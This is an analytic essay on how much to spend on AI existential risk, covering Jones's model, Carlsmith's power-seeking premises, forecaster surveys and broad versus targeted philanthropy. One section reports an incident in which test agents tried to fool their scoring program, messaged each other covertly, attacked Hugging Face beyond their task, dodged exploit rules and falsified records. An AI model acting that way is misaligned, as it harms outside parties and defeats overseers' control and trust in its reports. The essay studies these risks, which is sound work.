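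If cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, spending $10 billion on AI risk breaks even when it has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies a 1 in 10,000 chance for the same money. A government that cared only about its living citizens could therefore approve the spending even if that guess were several times too high. However, their guess covers a whole century, and a catastrophe in 2100 would kill few of today's adults.

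### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones points out that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He finds the comparison suggestive, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the economy produces per person in a year.

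In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is over. If s is the share of income that she should spend on safety, then

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a v of about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, and she should spend about 1.8% of her income.

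The full model lets η change as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
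| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety work can raise or lower the best share of GDP to spend on it. Spending less makes sense both when the work barely reduces the risk and when it is so effective that a smaller sum is enough. A large optimal share is therefore not evidence that safety research is cost-effective.

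The best share can also be zero. Jones multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of the removable risk in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3, and spending makes sense only when it is above 1. If a year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6. If the risk were 0.1%, the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, the product would be 0.3. In either case the typical person should spend nothing, unless safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

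Spending may well reduce risk more per dollar than Jones's baseline implies. In that baseline, spending a year's GDP, around $31 trillion, lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about thirty times as much per dollar. The comparison is loose because their package also covers other dangers, but they assume that some cheap and useful projects still lack funding, while Jones's baseline includes no such projects.

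Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. On average, the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean there is a two-thirds chance that such spending is justified. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the right number, only that it was far above current spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and find that even at a risk of about 1%, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid the danger. Both results estimate what safety would be worth, but a government that accepted them would still have to find projects that produce it.

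### A stricter test for donors

A government that will pay $14.2 million to save a life can approve many projects that a donor should turn down. Bednets save a life for about $4,100, so a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should apply a standard about 3,500 times stricter.

Counting only people alive today, spending on AI risk can be worthwhile by a government's standards but save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80,000 lives saved at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Counting only Americans, the cost is about $300,000 per life, which American regulators would consider very cheap. To match bednets on the living alone, the $160 million grant to Resolution would need about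 a 1 in 205,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, but at Greaves and MacAskill's rate it has about a 1 in 600,000 chance.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the forecaster Eli Lifland disputes the claim that donors should have the same priorities whether or not they care about future people, and he finds such a coincidence suspicious. His own rough estimate still favours work on AI. He interprets a figure from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, already several years old when he used it, to mean that $3 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If that risk is 10%, the money would save eight million living people in expectation, at $375 each. He puts bednets at $4,500 and work on animal welfare at the equivalent of $450. Lifland treats these figures as roughly equal because such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

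His $375 is far below the $12,500 implied by Greaves and MacAskill's figures, although he expects each dollar to remove a smaller fraction of the risk than they do. His figure is lower because he puts the risk at 10%, while they put it at 0.1%. For a longtermist, a vast future can make up for a low probability, but the case that counts only people alive today depends on the danger being fairly large and fairly soon. As one commenter on the post observed, estimates for a whole century overstate the benefit to people alive today, since most of them will die of other causes before it ends.

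Another commenter replied that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that after tens of billions more, an extra donation might do 10 to 100 times less good. If Lifland's $375 describes the early spending, the cost would rise to between $3,750, which is close to that of bednets, and $37,500. A donor could then support AI work for the sake of living people until the cheap opportunities ran out. Lifland wasn't sure that such a young field had any cheap opportunities. He also wondered whether its past work, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm.

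### Where longtermists would go further

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government should stop spending more on reducing risk when the added benefit to its citizens no longer covers the cost. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would spend beyond that point. Shulman and Thornley think it might raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments only for what ordinary analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people.

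They also argue that longtermists would lose little by this compromise, because the best projects already pass the ordinary test and each project leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that civilisation never recovers if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point more.

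Whether this holds for AI depends on how quickly the returns fall. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that they are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion would then reduce risk as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the ordinary test justified only $10 billion, longtermists who accepted that limit would give up a great deal.

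The two approaches also weigh disasters differently. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, begin with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only the living will think it about 1% worse. A longtermist may think it much worse than that, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that standard population models do not make preventing extinction uniquely cost-effective, so even people who care about future generations can dispute how much extra priority it deserves.

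Refuges are the clearest practical case, because a bunker that shelters a few thousand people hardly changes the number of deaths but could save the human future. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for refuges on citizens' concern for later generations, and they calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough to build extensive ones. A permanent dictatorship is harder to fit into their method because it might kill relatively few people, and a calculation based on statistical lives would then leave out almost everything that makes it terrible.

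People alive today may also have more to gain from advanced AI than to lose. In later slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction they should accept in return for 10% annual growth. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, they should accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured diseases and halved the death rate, they should accept about 25% even under that assumption, since it makes little difference to someone whether cancer or AI kills her. A longtermist would disagree, because extinction, unlike cancer, also prevents future generations from existing. Someone who counts only the living could therefore support generous spending on safety and still want AI companies to move fast.

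## How likely an AI catastrophe is

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, Jones's baseline is 1%, and Lifland tried 10%. If $1 billion removes the same fraction of the risk in each case, it saves a hundred times as many lives at 10% as at 0.1%. All three analyses took the risk as an input. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it from an account of how the catastrophe would happen.

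### Six premises

Carlsmith considers one kind of catastrophe, in which people build AI agents that seek power in ways nobody intended and humanity permanently loses control. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he expects agents to seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. He estimates the chance of this catastrophe by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each percentage below assumes that the premises before it are true.

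1. *Building the relevant systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.* These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a fairly accurate picture of what they could do with more power.
2. *People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.* Carlsmith expects planning to be useful for many of the jobs we want AI to do. He sets a low bar for an incentive: if people want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Most of the other 20% is for the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems can do the work instead.
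3. *Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use: 40%.* Developers search for systems that perform well on some measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. A system might also behave well only until its developers release it. But Carlsmith thought that training against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults.
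4. *Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.* That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments would try hard to avoid such losses, and smaller accidents would probably warn them first. On the other hand, there are many developers, and the least careful ones put pressure on the rest.
5. *The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.* After a disaster, people might recall products, pass laws or agree on international bans. They have refrained from cloning humans, and nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents, or if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones.
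6. *This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.* Someone might hope that very intelligent machines would all arrive at good goals. Carlsmith doubts it. A program designed to lose at chess doesn't discover, as it becomes more intelligent, that winning is objectively right.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly.

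In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that this technology would destroy humanity's entire future. This claim is broader, with no deadline or list of premises. He had a financial reason to play the danger down, since he was about to join Anthropic, which builds the technology, and planned to accept shares in the company. But he had also admitted in 2021 that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it.

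### Changing one number

| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 (possible to build) is certain | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 (safety is much harder) rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 (permanent loss of power) both rise to 80% | 20.6% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both fall to 10% | 0.3% |

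Premises 1, 2 and 6 are already so high that making all three certain would raise the total to only 10.4%. People who think the risk is far above that must therefore expect safe systems to be hard to build, or expect people to fail to correct dangerous ones. Getting down to Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% takes a lot of doubt. Halving all six of Carlsmith's probabilities gives 0.08%.

Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. For the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set premise 4 too low and that 4% was more accurate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Shah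 used Carlsmith's premises.

### Why multiplying can give too low an answer

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He also objected to the method because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give every step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give about one chance in 64 and three give about one in eight, so the number of steps can determine the answer regardless of the subject.

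The method is least accurate when one unknown fact affects several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances together gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three fail is half of 72.9% plus half of 0.1%, or 36.5%. It is higher because the first failure is strong evidence that AI is very hard to control, which makes the other safeguards likely to fail too.

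Carlsmith's percentages are meant to allow for this, since each assumes the earlier premises are true. Soares objects that people don't adjust enough when they imagine those premises coming true. Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares got 77% from that version, compared with 69% from the longer one.

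Soares suggested doing the exercise in reverse, by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent. A person who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that we have a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith rightly pointed out that we might survive without meeting all three conditions, but Soares makes the same objection to multiplying the steps to catastrophe, because a catastrophe might also happen without all six of Carlsmith's steps.

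Carlsmith also leaves out catastrophes in which AI does what its owner wants, such as the permanent dictatorship described earlier. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, includes them. It estimates that if somebody builds AI with general abilities like ours by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 6% from loss of control and 12% from all AI-related causes. A funder can count all 12% when deciding whether AI is dangerous, but perhaps only the 6% from loss of control when deciding what alignment research is worth.

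### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The organisers paid them to exchange arguments for months. At the end, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate had hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had built their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and that success may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The specialists knew more about AI, but some of them had probably entered the field because they were worried about it.

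In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which matches the median in the earlier survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite. But when the researchers asked a different group how likely this outcome was to result from people failing to control AI, the median answer was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question apparently matters about as much as Carlsmith's choice between 40% and 80% for a premise.

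Katja Grace has led four rounds of this survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. A well-run survey can show that worry about extinction isn't confined to a few activists, but not that the respondents are good at predicting catastrophes. Writing machine learning papers gives them little practice at making such predictions.

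*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest panel figures, from a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June. The panel estimated how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers from the panel's AI experts.

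| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

More than seven billion people could survive an event that meets the table's definition, so a longtermist concerned with existential catastrophe would need a lower number. But the definition also excludes a permanent dictatorship that killed few people. The panel considered authoritarian government separately. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian, and the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that the number would reach at least four by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Most authoritarian regimes have eventually ended, so only a small part of that 25% is the chance of a permanent loss.

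The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022 the superforecasters had thought extinction much less likely than the specialists did. It is consistent to expect accidents but doubt that any will end humanity, because people might respond to the early ones. Some of the panel's forecasters gave this reason for doubting that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity.

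None of these medians reflects a consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, records wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI.

### Doubts about explosive growth and power-seeking

Thorstad also rejects the singularity hypothesis, the modern version of I. J. Good's idea about self-improving machines. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up all the others, and that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability.

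The disagreement is about how quickly AI research gets harder and how quickly AI speeds it up. Suppose each generation of AI takes 30% more research to build than the last, but does research 20% faster. Then each generation takes about 8% longer to arrive than the last, and there is no explosion. If each generation instead takes only 10% more research, it arrives about 8% sooner, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Small errors in either rate can reverse the conclusion.

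Carlsmith's argument doesn't require explosive growth, so it would still stand if Thorstad were right about this. Slow progress would mainly make premise 5 less likely, because people would have more time to notice failures and correct them. But they could still fail to act, for instance because each country fears that the others won't.

Thorstad's second objection concerns premises 3 and 4. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. In a much simplified version of a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. If the four outcomes are given different rewards at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four, so staying on is better for most possible goals.

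Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such results don't establish the kind of power-seeking that the argument for catastrophe needs. A robot that stays on to finish its work is very different from one that overthrows humanity, and engineers don't pick a system's goals at random. I think the best reply is that Carlsmith's case doesn't depend on a theorem. He argued informally that power is useful, then gave his argument probabilities well below 100%. But if the theorems don't support those probabilities, they need other evidence, and the obvious place to look is the behaviour of real systems.

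### The attack on Hugging Face

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in the tasks people gave them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The first public example came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

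OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Some ruined their own chances of passing to collect information for the others.

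At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with those records. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though all the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. The agents believed the scoring program would read the records, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive that program rather than people.

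The attack supports the first part of Carlsmith's premise 4, that some systems will seek unauthorised power. The agents gained access to computers and private systems because it helped them pass a test, and Carlsmith expected power-seeking to arise in this way, as a means to an ordinary goal. The attack also gives some support to premise 1, since hundreds of agents planned and divided up work over several days. But the damage was far below $1 trillion, and the agents were being tested. About 5% of them were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

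Premise 3 is harder to judge. The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in each target, and many of them put enormous effort into getting around that rule. The developer therefore failed to get obedient agents despite having every reason to want them. However, the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. One researcher at OpenAI also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Faults like these might be fairly easy to fix. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

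The attack does not settle premise 5. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and OpenAI later deactivated the research model, so people regained control. But OpenAI has said that agents also compromised some of its own systems, and that this continued after 13 July. METR did not investigate that later period. It also did not assess whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the most important thing to know before changing the 40%.

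If a reader raised premise 4 from 65% to 90% because of the attack, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%. Raising premise 1 to 95% as well would increase it to 10.4%. That change is substantial, but raising premises 3 and 5 to 80% would increase the total more.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed years earlier about whether such warnings would help. Carlsmith thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, there could be research bans and intense international coordination. Soares doubted that we would get such a warning, because an AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone else too. The July attack was far too small to settle their disagreement, but it shows that developers can get some warning.

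### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should think of AI as a normal technology, like electricity. After a method is invented, people have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work before they can use them, which usually takes decades. An AI system's ability also isn't the same as power, because people can limit its access, audit it and keep other systems in reserve, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

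The July attack fits this view in some respects. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had designed to keep its users apart, which is an ordinary security mistake with an ordinary remedy. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if AI companies are the first to give AI agents wide access. The agents also extended their own access, so the people in charge had not really decided what the agents could reach.

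In a philosophical review of popular arguments against AI existential risk, Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) discuss a related argument that a catastrophe would take many steps, each with a checkpoint where people could intervene. With five independent checkpoints that each catch 90% of dangerous systems, only one in 100,000 would get past them all. This figure depends on the checkpoints being independent. If a system that can deceive one checkpoint can deceive the other four, nearly one in ten gets through.

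METR's investigation had this problem. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies from the model, but they couldn't rule them out. More checkpoints make people safer, but less so if AI systems operate them.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. That may be true, and a funder could reasonably worry about it, but it has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is.

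### Whether the estimates should guide decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. People forecasting AI extinction have no comparable record and no equivalent theory of how AI will develop, so they have to rely on personal judgement. We can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting elections, but not whether she is right to say 0.1% instead of 1% about an event that would happen at most once.

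Carlsmith calls his own numbers unstable, so he accepts much of this scepticism. But he replies that our actions often amount to bets about the future, whether or not we write down a forecast. A funder who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or the work is useless.

This reply is more convincing for a donor than for a government. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law against training large AI models would restrict everyone on that basis, including people who put the risk at 0.01%. A donor who funds research is mostly using her own money.

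She also doesn't need a precise number. If $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, the spending saves living people as cheaply as bednets once the risk to them is about 0.3%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% in 2022 was slightly above that, although an estimate that runs to 2100 overstates the danger to people alive today. At the experts' 3%, the spending would be about ten times as cost-effective as bednets, before counting any future generations. But if $1 billion prevents only 0.01% of catastrophes, the break-even risk rises to about 30%, higher than nearly all the estimates above. The donor couldn't learn from a better forecast of the danger whether $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes or 0.01%.

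## Targeted work compared with broad improvement of society

A donor who thinks advanced AI is dangerous could pay for research on AI. She could also pay for better schools, calmer relations between the United States and China, or more competent government, in the hope that a wiser world would handle AI better. According to the argument's third premise, a dollar spent directly on AI risk reduces the danger more than a dollar spent on these broader improvements.

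Beckstead would call the AI research *targeted*, because it aims at a specific effect on the far future. He would call the schools *broad*, because their long-run value lies in ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, for example, the child has a better life, her parents have more free time, and she grows up to be a more productive worker. Everyone who benefits then affects other people. Some work falls in between, such as teaching children to be good stewards of the future. Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, describes the choice as either preparing for specific pivotal challenges or improving humanity's general capacity to deal with many kinds of challenges.

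*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, suggests counting the steps between the work and its effect, and the separate routes by which the work could help. Bednets save lives by one route with three steps: someone delivers a net, a family hangs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many routes, each with many steps.

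| Work | Steps to a lower AI risk | Routes to a safer future | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety fellowship | Several: a graduate trains, finds a job and develops a method, and a company adopts it | Mostly one | Targeted |
| Forecasting institution | Several: forecasters see a danger coming, and officials believe them and act | Many, including pandemics and wars | In between |
| Great-power diplomacy | Many, unless the talks are about AI | Many | Broad, unless the talks are about AI |
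| General scientific education | Very many | Very many, though some of its effects bring dangerous technology sooner | Broad |

The fellowship can reduce risk only indirectly, through several steps, but it is still targeted because nearly all its value depends on AI safety research being useful. The same organisation can do both targeted and broad work. If a donor hires a forecasting institute to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, that project is targeted, even if the institute spends the rest of the year on elections and epidemics.

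### Why broad work might be better

Supporters of broad work often imagine people in the past trying to help future generations. Beckstead imagines a man in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants future people to have them. He couldn't usefully draft a design, but he could become a teacher or resist political and religious threats to science. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, computation or most of modern economics. She would almost certainly pick the wrong specific issue, but she might correctly guess that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who tries to save humanity by studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by contributing to the growth and science that eventually produced vaccines and rockets.

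Broad work can also help with dangers that nobody has identified yet. A country with good scientists and honest officials is better prepared for an unfamiliar disease or weapon. Broad work is useful in more scenarios than targeted work. If AI turns out to be easy to control, a fellowship in AI safety will have achieved little, but a decade without a great-power war is valuable whatever happens with AI.

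MacAskill gives a mathematical reason for improving many things at once. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as how wisely people use space and how well they treat digital minds, and we expect to score 50% on each. The product is 3.1% of the maximum. Raising one factor by 25 points increases it to 4.7%, and raising each of the five by 5 points increases it to 5.0%. The difference is small, but work that makes powerful people more thoughtful might improve all five factors with the effort needed to improve one.

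### Why targeted work might be better

The imaginary donors of 1500 and 1800 knew almost nothing about the dangers that would eventually matter. Toby Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so we can study the sources of the danger as those donors could not. Targeted work on well-understood problems has sometimes been very effective, as with the asteroid survey and bednets. AI is a harder case than either, because researchers can test today's models but have to guess how much of what they learn will apply to systems capable of taking over.

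According to the EA Forum entry, Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding. If each doubling of spending on a problem achieves about the same amount, an extra million dollars matters much less where billions are already being spent. If broad work already receives 10,000 times as much money, an extra million dollars would do as much good there only if doubling broad spending reduced existential risk 10,000 times as much as doubling targeted spending. That is a strong reason to favour targeted work, but only if the work achieves something. Studying the Devil, for example, would not have been worthwhile even if nobody else had been doing it. Some kinds of broad work are also neglected, despite the high total funding. Greaves and Tarsney think that long-term forecasting is quite neglected and that many health systems in poor countries are dramatically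 short of resources.

Targeted work can also influence an outcome at the moment it becomes permanent. Beckstead distinguishes speeding up the world's development from changing its course. Somebody else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison had not, so the main long-run effect of his work was that light bulbs arrived sooner. The framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and Americans have found it hard to change since. Most economic and scientific progress is more like the light bulb, but decisions about advanced AI may be more like the Constitution if the first developers settle questions that nobody can later reopen.

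Broad progress may also bring the danger closer. Better science teaching produces people who make AI more capable as well as people who make it safer. Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth reduces total risk because it shortens the time of perils, but Greaves and Tarsney find this inconclusive. They suggest that the risk might depend on the values of the governments and companies that first develop AI with general abilities like ours. If those values tend to improve over time, faster growth would bring the technology before they had improved as much. So it is unclear whether growth raises or lowers existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney are more confident that education, foresight and avoiding great-power war would lower it, though they don't know by how much.

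Premise 3 is therefore easiest to defend when the alternative is economic growth or general schooling. It is much harder to defend when the alternative is diplomacy between the countries that lead in AI, which could affect how carefully they develop it, or forecasting that gives governments more warning.

### How far the standard argument extends

Greaves and Tarsney define *minimal longtermism* as the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. *Expansive longtermism* holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true for decades even if people spent more than half of the world's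 income on improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal view.

Most decisions do not involve a free choice between causes. A transport minister can't give the tram budget to AI safety researchers, because higher authorities or the courts would stop him. Someone who holds the expansive view could reply that even breakfast affects the far future, because a nutritious one makes you more productive, which slightly raises economic growth and so slightly changes humanity's long-run prospects. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, since the effect gets weaker with every link. A foundation that can fund any cause can therefore have a strong reason to fund AI work even if not every ministry and household does.

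The minimal view also leaves open how much money AI work should get. To illustrate this, Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its income, and that the value of an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles. They compare an extra dollar spent on existential risk with one given to someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone in the world $500 would take 4% of the world's income.

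Suppose a dollar spent on existential risk now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the poor person. Spending on risk would have to rise tenfold, to 0.01% of income, before the two dollars did equal good. The best ratio of consumption to risk reduction is then 4 to 0.01, so the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on risk. If the dollar spent on risk does 10,000 times as much good, spending would have to rise to 10% of income before the two dollars did equal good. The best ratio is then 4 to 10, so the world should spend about 71% of its income on risk, leaving roughly $3,600 per person for everything else.

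People who support AI work can therefore disagree widely about the right budget. Lifland's rough figures, which count only people alive today, suggest that it saves about 12 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate puts the advantage at 4,000 times. Greaves and Tarsney also think returns to highly focused work might fall quickly. After a fairly modest investment in alignment research and arms control, the best ways to reduce existential risk might be good government, a healthy economy and an educated public. Premise 3 could then hold for the next billion dollars but not for a later billion.

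### Other ways to improve the far future

Greaves and Tarsney also consider four approaches that are not mainly about reducing existential risk.

*Patient philanthropy* means investing money now so that future altruists have more to spend. It can do more good than giving today even if good opportunities become scarcer, as long as the money grows faster than the opportunities shrink. Most donors prefer quick results, so there is probably too little saving of this kind. Somebody might seize the fund, its later trustees might spend it badly, or people might need it less by then. Greaves and Tarsney still find it very plausible that some more long-term saving would be an improvement.

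They are less convinced by *faster economic growth*. Extra income seems to matter less to people once they are rich, and the Earth can support only so many people at once. If welfare eventually plateaus, faster growth just gets us there sooner, so the gain is limited however long the plateau lasts.

*Space settlement* could raise the plateau itself. As the universe expands, we can reach fewer galaxies each year, so settlers who leave earlier can use more of them. A donor could support new propulsion technology, bases on the Moon, or laws that would let countries share the benefits. But Bostrom argues that making settlement more likely matters more than making it faster, and extinction would prevent it. So someone who finds settlement attractive also has a strong reason to fund work on AI risk.

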